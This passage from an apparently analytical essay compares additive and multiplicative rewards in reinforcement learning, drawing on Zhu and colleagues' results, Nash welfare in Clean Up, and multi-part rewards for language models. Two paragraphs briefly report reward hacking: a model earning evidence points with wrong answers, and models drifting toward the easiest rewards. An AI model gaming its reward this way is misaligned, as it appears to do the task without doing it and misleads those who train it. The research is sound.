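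| Training reward | Math | Writing | Ambiguous questions | Harmful or harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User score | 0.378 + 0.519 = 0.897 | 0.472 + 0.664 = 1.136 | 0.735 + 0.500 = 1.235 | 0.751 + 0.442 = 1.193 |
| Model score | 0.303 + 0.642 = 0.945 | 0.261 + 0.839 = 1.100 | 0.561 + 0.877 = 1.438 | 0.531 + 0.771 = 1.302 |
| Sum | 0.292 + 0.626 = 0.918 | 0.397 + 0.780 = 1.177 | 0.618 + 0.798 = 1.416 | 0.620 + 0.804 = 1.424 |
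| Square root of product | 0.417 + 0.611 = 1.028 | 0.465 + 0.753 = 1.218 | 0.656 + 0.816 = 1.472 | 0.622 + 0.824 = 1.446 |

Zhu and colleagues emphasize that training on the product gave the highest geometric mean of the two scores, on average 7.2 percent above the best alternative. It also gave the highest total on all four tasks. On math and ambiguous questions, even training on the model score alone gave a higher total than training on the sum.

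Training on a single score also failed to maximize that score in some cases. On math, training on the user score alone produced a lower user score (0.378) than training on the product (0.417). On the harmful or harmless requests, training on the model score alone produced a lower model score (0.771) than training on the product (0.824). So training didn't reliably maximize its target, and the results in the table partly reflect how easy each reward is to learn from.

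On math, most of the product's advantage came from better answers, which suit both parties, rather than from a fairer compromise between them. The version trained on the product solved 49.8 percent of the problems, while the version trained on the sum solved 41.9 percent and wrote outputs about two and a half times as long. Answer quality has a combined weight of 0.9 in the two scores, so the extra correct answers explain about 0.07 of the 0.11 difference in the totals.

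The product may have helped by directing more training effort to the lower score, which was the user score. At the sum-trained version's average scores on math, a small gain in the user score raises the square root of the product about 2.1 times (0.626/0.292) as much as an equal gain in the model score. A weighted sum that gave the user score twice the weight would push training in nearly the same direction at that point. Zhu and colleagues tried only equal weights, so we can't tell from their experiment whether multiplying was necessary.

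Chance may explain some of the smaller gaps. Zhu and colleagues do not report the spread across training runs for these scores, but four settings appear twice in their appendix, in a check on the weights within each score. Between the paired results, the share of responses that reached the Pareto frontier differs by 0.3 to 2.9 percentage points. By that measure, the sum did better than the product on writing (16.3 percent compared with 9.7) and on the harmful or harmless requests (80.2 percent compared with 75.2). The product still won most direct comparisons. On writing, its response was better by both scores for 123 prompts and worse by both for 14.

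The paper says that the model looks for the action with the largest geometric mean in its written reasoning, but the instruction in the appendix prompt is to maximize "LLM + user", and the prompt allows negative payoffs. The product determined the training reward, while the model was instructed to add. The results are therefore evidence about training on a product, not about a model that multiplies payoffs when it chooses an action.

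Zhu and colleagues also asked three people to rate responses from 1 to 5. The product-trained model averaged 4.15, compared with 3.73 for a model that had only imitated good answers. The comparison didn't include the model trained on the sum, so the ratings don't show which formula users would prefer.

### A better criterion or an easier signal

Training agents on each formula and scoring all of them by both can separate two possible advantages of the product, as a measure of welfare and as a training signal. If training works well, each group should outscore the other on the formula it was trained on, and the agents trained on the product should reach a lower total because the product favors fairer outcomes. If the agents trained on the product score higher on both formulas, as in Clean Up and on Zhu and colleagues' tasks, the product was a better training signal. Someone who cares only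 about the total could then train on the product and still reject it as a measure of welfare.

Other remedies can improve the learning signal without changing the goal. In teams with a shared reward, for example, each agent can receive a difference reward, which is the team's result minus what the team would achieve if a default policy replaced that agent. This removes much of the noise that the other agents' rewards add. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) notes that such teams have an unambiguous goal, and that the remaining difficulty is getting separate agents to settle on the same optimum.

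Another remedy is to adjust the weights of a sum during training. Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, found that fixed weights steer language models toward whichever rewards are easiest to earn. This may explain why Zhu and colleagues' sum-trained version almost always got the format right. Yuan and colleagues shift weight toward rewards that are lagging, unstable or no longer improving, which improved both balance and task performance compared with fixed weights. Logarithms also shift weight toward lagging rewards, so the product's success may be due more to changing weights than to multiplication.

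A researcher can also avoid the training problem by using the formulas only to choose among agents that have already learned. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (2026) does this for several games, and in Clean Up with five agents the choice of formula matters a great deal:

| Measure used to choose | Apples | Nash welfare |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 1,405 | 65 |
| Nash welfare | 1,353 | 270 |

In the second row the agents average about 271 apples each, so a Nash welfare of 270 means that they share almost equally. Choosing this row gives up less than 4 percent of the total. In another game, Escape Room, choosing by Nash welfare rejects a setting that produces more but leaves the poorest agent with a loss. The choice of criterion has no effect on how the agents trained, so these differences come from the criteria themselves.

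Choosing a setting for its total doesn't guarantee the highest total in later runs. For one type of agent in Clean Up, the setting chosen for its Nash welfare produced 1,710 apples in new runs, compared with 1,405 for the setting chosen for its total, though both figures varied widely between runs. The Nash welfare setting also left one agent with nothing. An unmodified product would have been 0, but the study adds 5 to each agent's return before multiplying, which weakens the protection for the worst-off.

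When training works well, the choice of objective within the CES family should make a visible difference. Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier*, warn that the best policy can be highly sensitive to this choice. They compute a small set of policies that contains a nearly optimal one for every member of the family from the minimum to the sum, and let the decision maker choose among them. *FairDICE* (2025) trains on objectives from the same family using a fixed set of past data, and adjusts the weights of an implicit weighted sum as it learns. It scores the resulting policies by both total utility and Nash welfare, which a fair comparison requires.

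### Multiplying the parts of one reward

Engineers who train language models also add or multiply rewards for qualities such as accuracy, format and brevity. These rewards do not represent the utilities of different agents, so fairness is irrelevant, but sums and products have similar strengths and weaknesses here.

A sum lets a model earn points for one thing while failing at another. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a reward that gave points for basing an answer on retrieved evidence and added points for getting it right. The model learned to collect the evidence points with wrong answers. *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models* (2025) describes a related problem, that many slightly good scores can hide one dangerously low score. It proposes transforming each reward before adding, so that shortfalls below an acceptable minimum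 matter more than gains above it.

Multiplying has the opposite weakness, because a single score of zero makes the whole product zero. *SCOPE-RL* (2026) avoids this by limiting how much each fault can lower the reward. It multiplies a score for useful reasoning steps by four factors, one for each type of fault. Each factor is 1 − λ·(share of steps with that fault), with λ below 1, so no factor can reach zero. If λ is 0.5 and 40 percent of the steps have one type of fault, that fault lowers the reward by a fifth. The reward is also multiplied by a score for brevity, so a short answer without useful steps still gets a reward of zero.

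*Self-Harmony* (2025) comes closest to a controlled comparison. It trains a language model on the answers the model gives most consistently to different wordings of a question. The multiplicative reward is the score for a correct answer times (1 − a penalty for bad format) times (1 − a penalty for too little variety). The additive reward subtracts the same penalties from the score. With typical penalties of 0.1 each, a correct answer with both faults earns 0.81 under multiplication and 0.80 under addition, while a wrong answer with both faults earns 0 and −0.2. With all other settings the same, the two versions performed about equally well by the end, and the multiplicative one learned only slightly faster at first. *Self-Harmony* nevertheless attributes its method's superior performance to multiplication, a claim this comparison doesn't support.

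Parts of a reward often overlap, which makes the weights in a sum misleading. *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* (2026) calculates the effect for rewards that have been put on a common scale. If two rewards have a correlation of 0.6 and weights of 0.8 and 0.2, separating them into uncorrelated components gives effective weights of about 0.82 and 0.44. The lighter reward therefore counts for over half as much as the heavier one, instead of a quarter. Zhu and colleagues' two scores overlap because both include answer quality. Correcting the weights makes the objective more faithful to the intended one, but here too that didn't make it a better training signal. Accuracy on new problems didn't improve, and when two rewards were nearly identical, the correction drove the lighter one down.

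Compressing only one part of a reward can also discourage cooperation. In *Learning in Multi-Objective Public Goods Games with Non-Linear Utilities*, Orzan, Acar and colleagues (2024) trained agents whose reward has two parts, what they get from a shared fund and what they keep. Each agent raises the first part to a power β and adds the second. In one of their public goods games, two players have 4 coins each and the fund multiplies contributions by 1.5. If the other player contributes, a player who also contributes gets 6 from the fund, while a player who keeps the coins gets 3 from the fund and still has the 4 coins.

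| β | Value of contributing | Value of keeping the coins |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 2.4 | 5.7 |
| 1 | 6 | 7 |
| 2 | 36 | 13 |

When β was below 1, the agents cooperated much less, whether or not they knew the fund's multiplier. The power compresses what cooperation produces but not the coins a player keeps. A weighted product of the players' payoffs would compress each player's whole payoff, including those coins.
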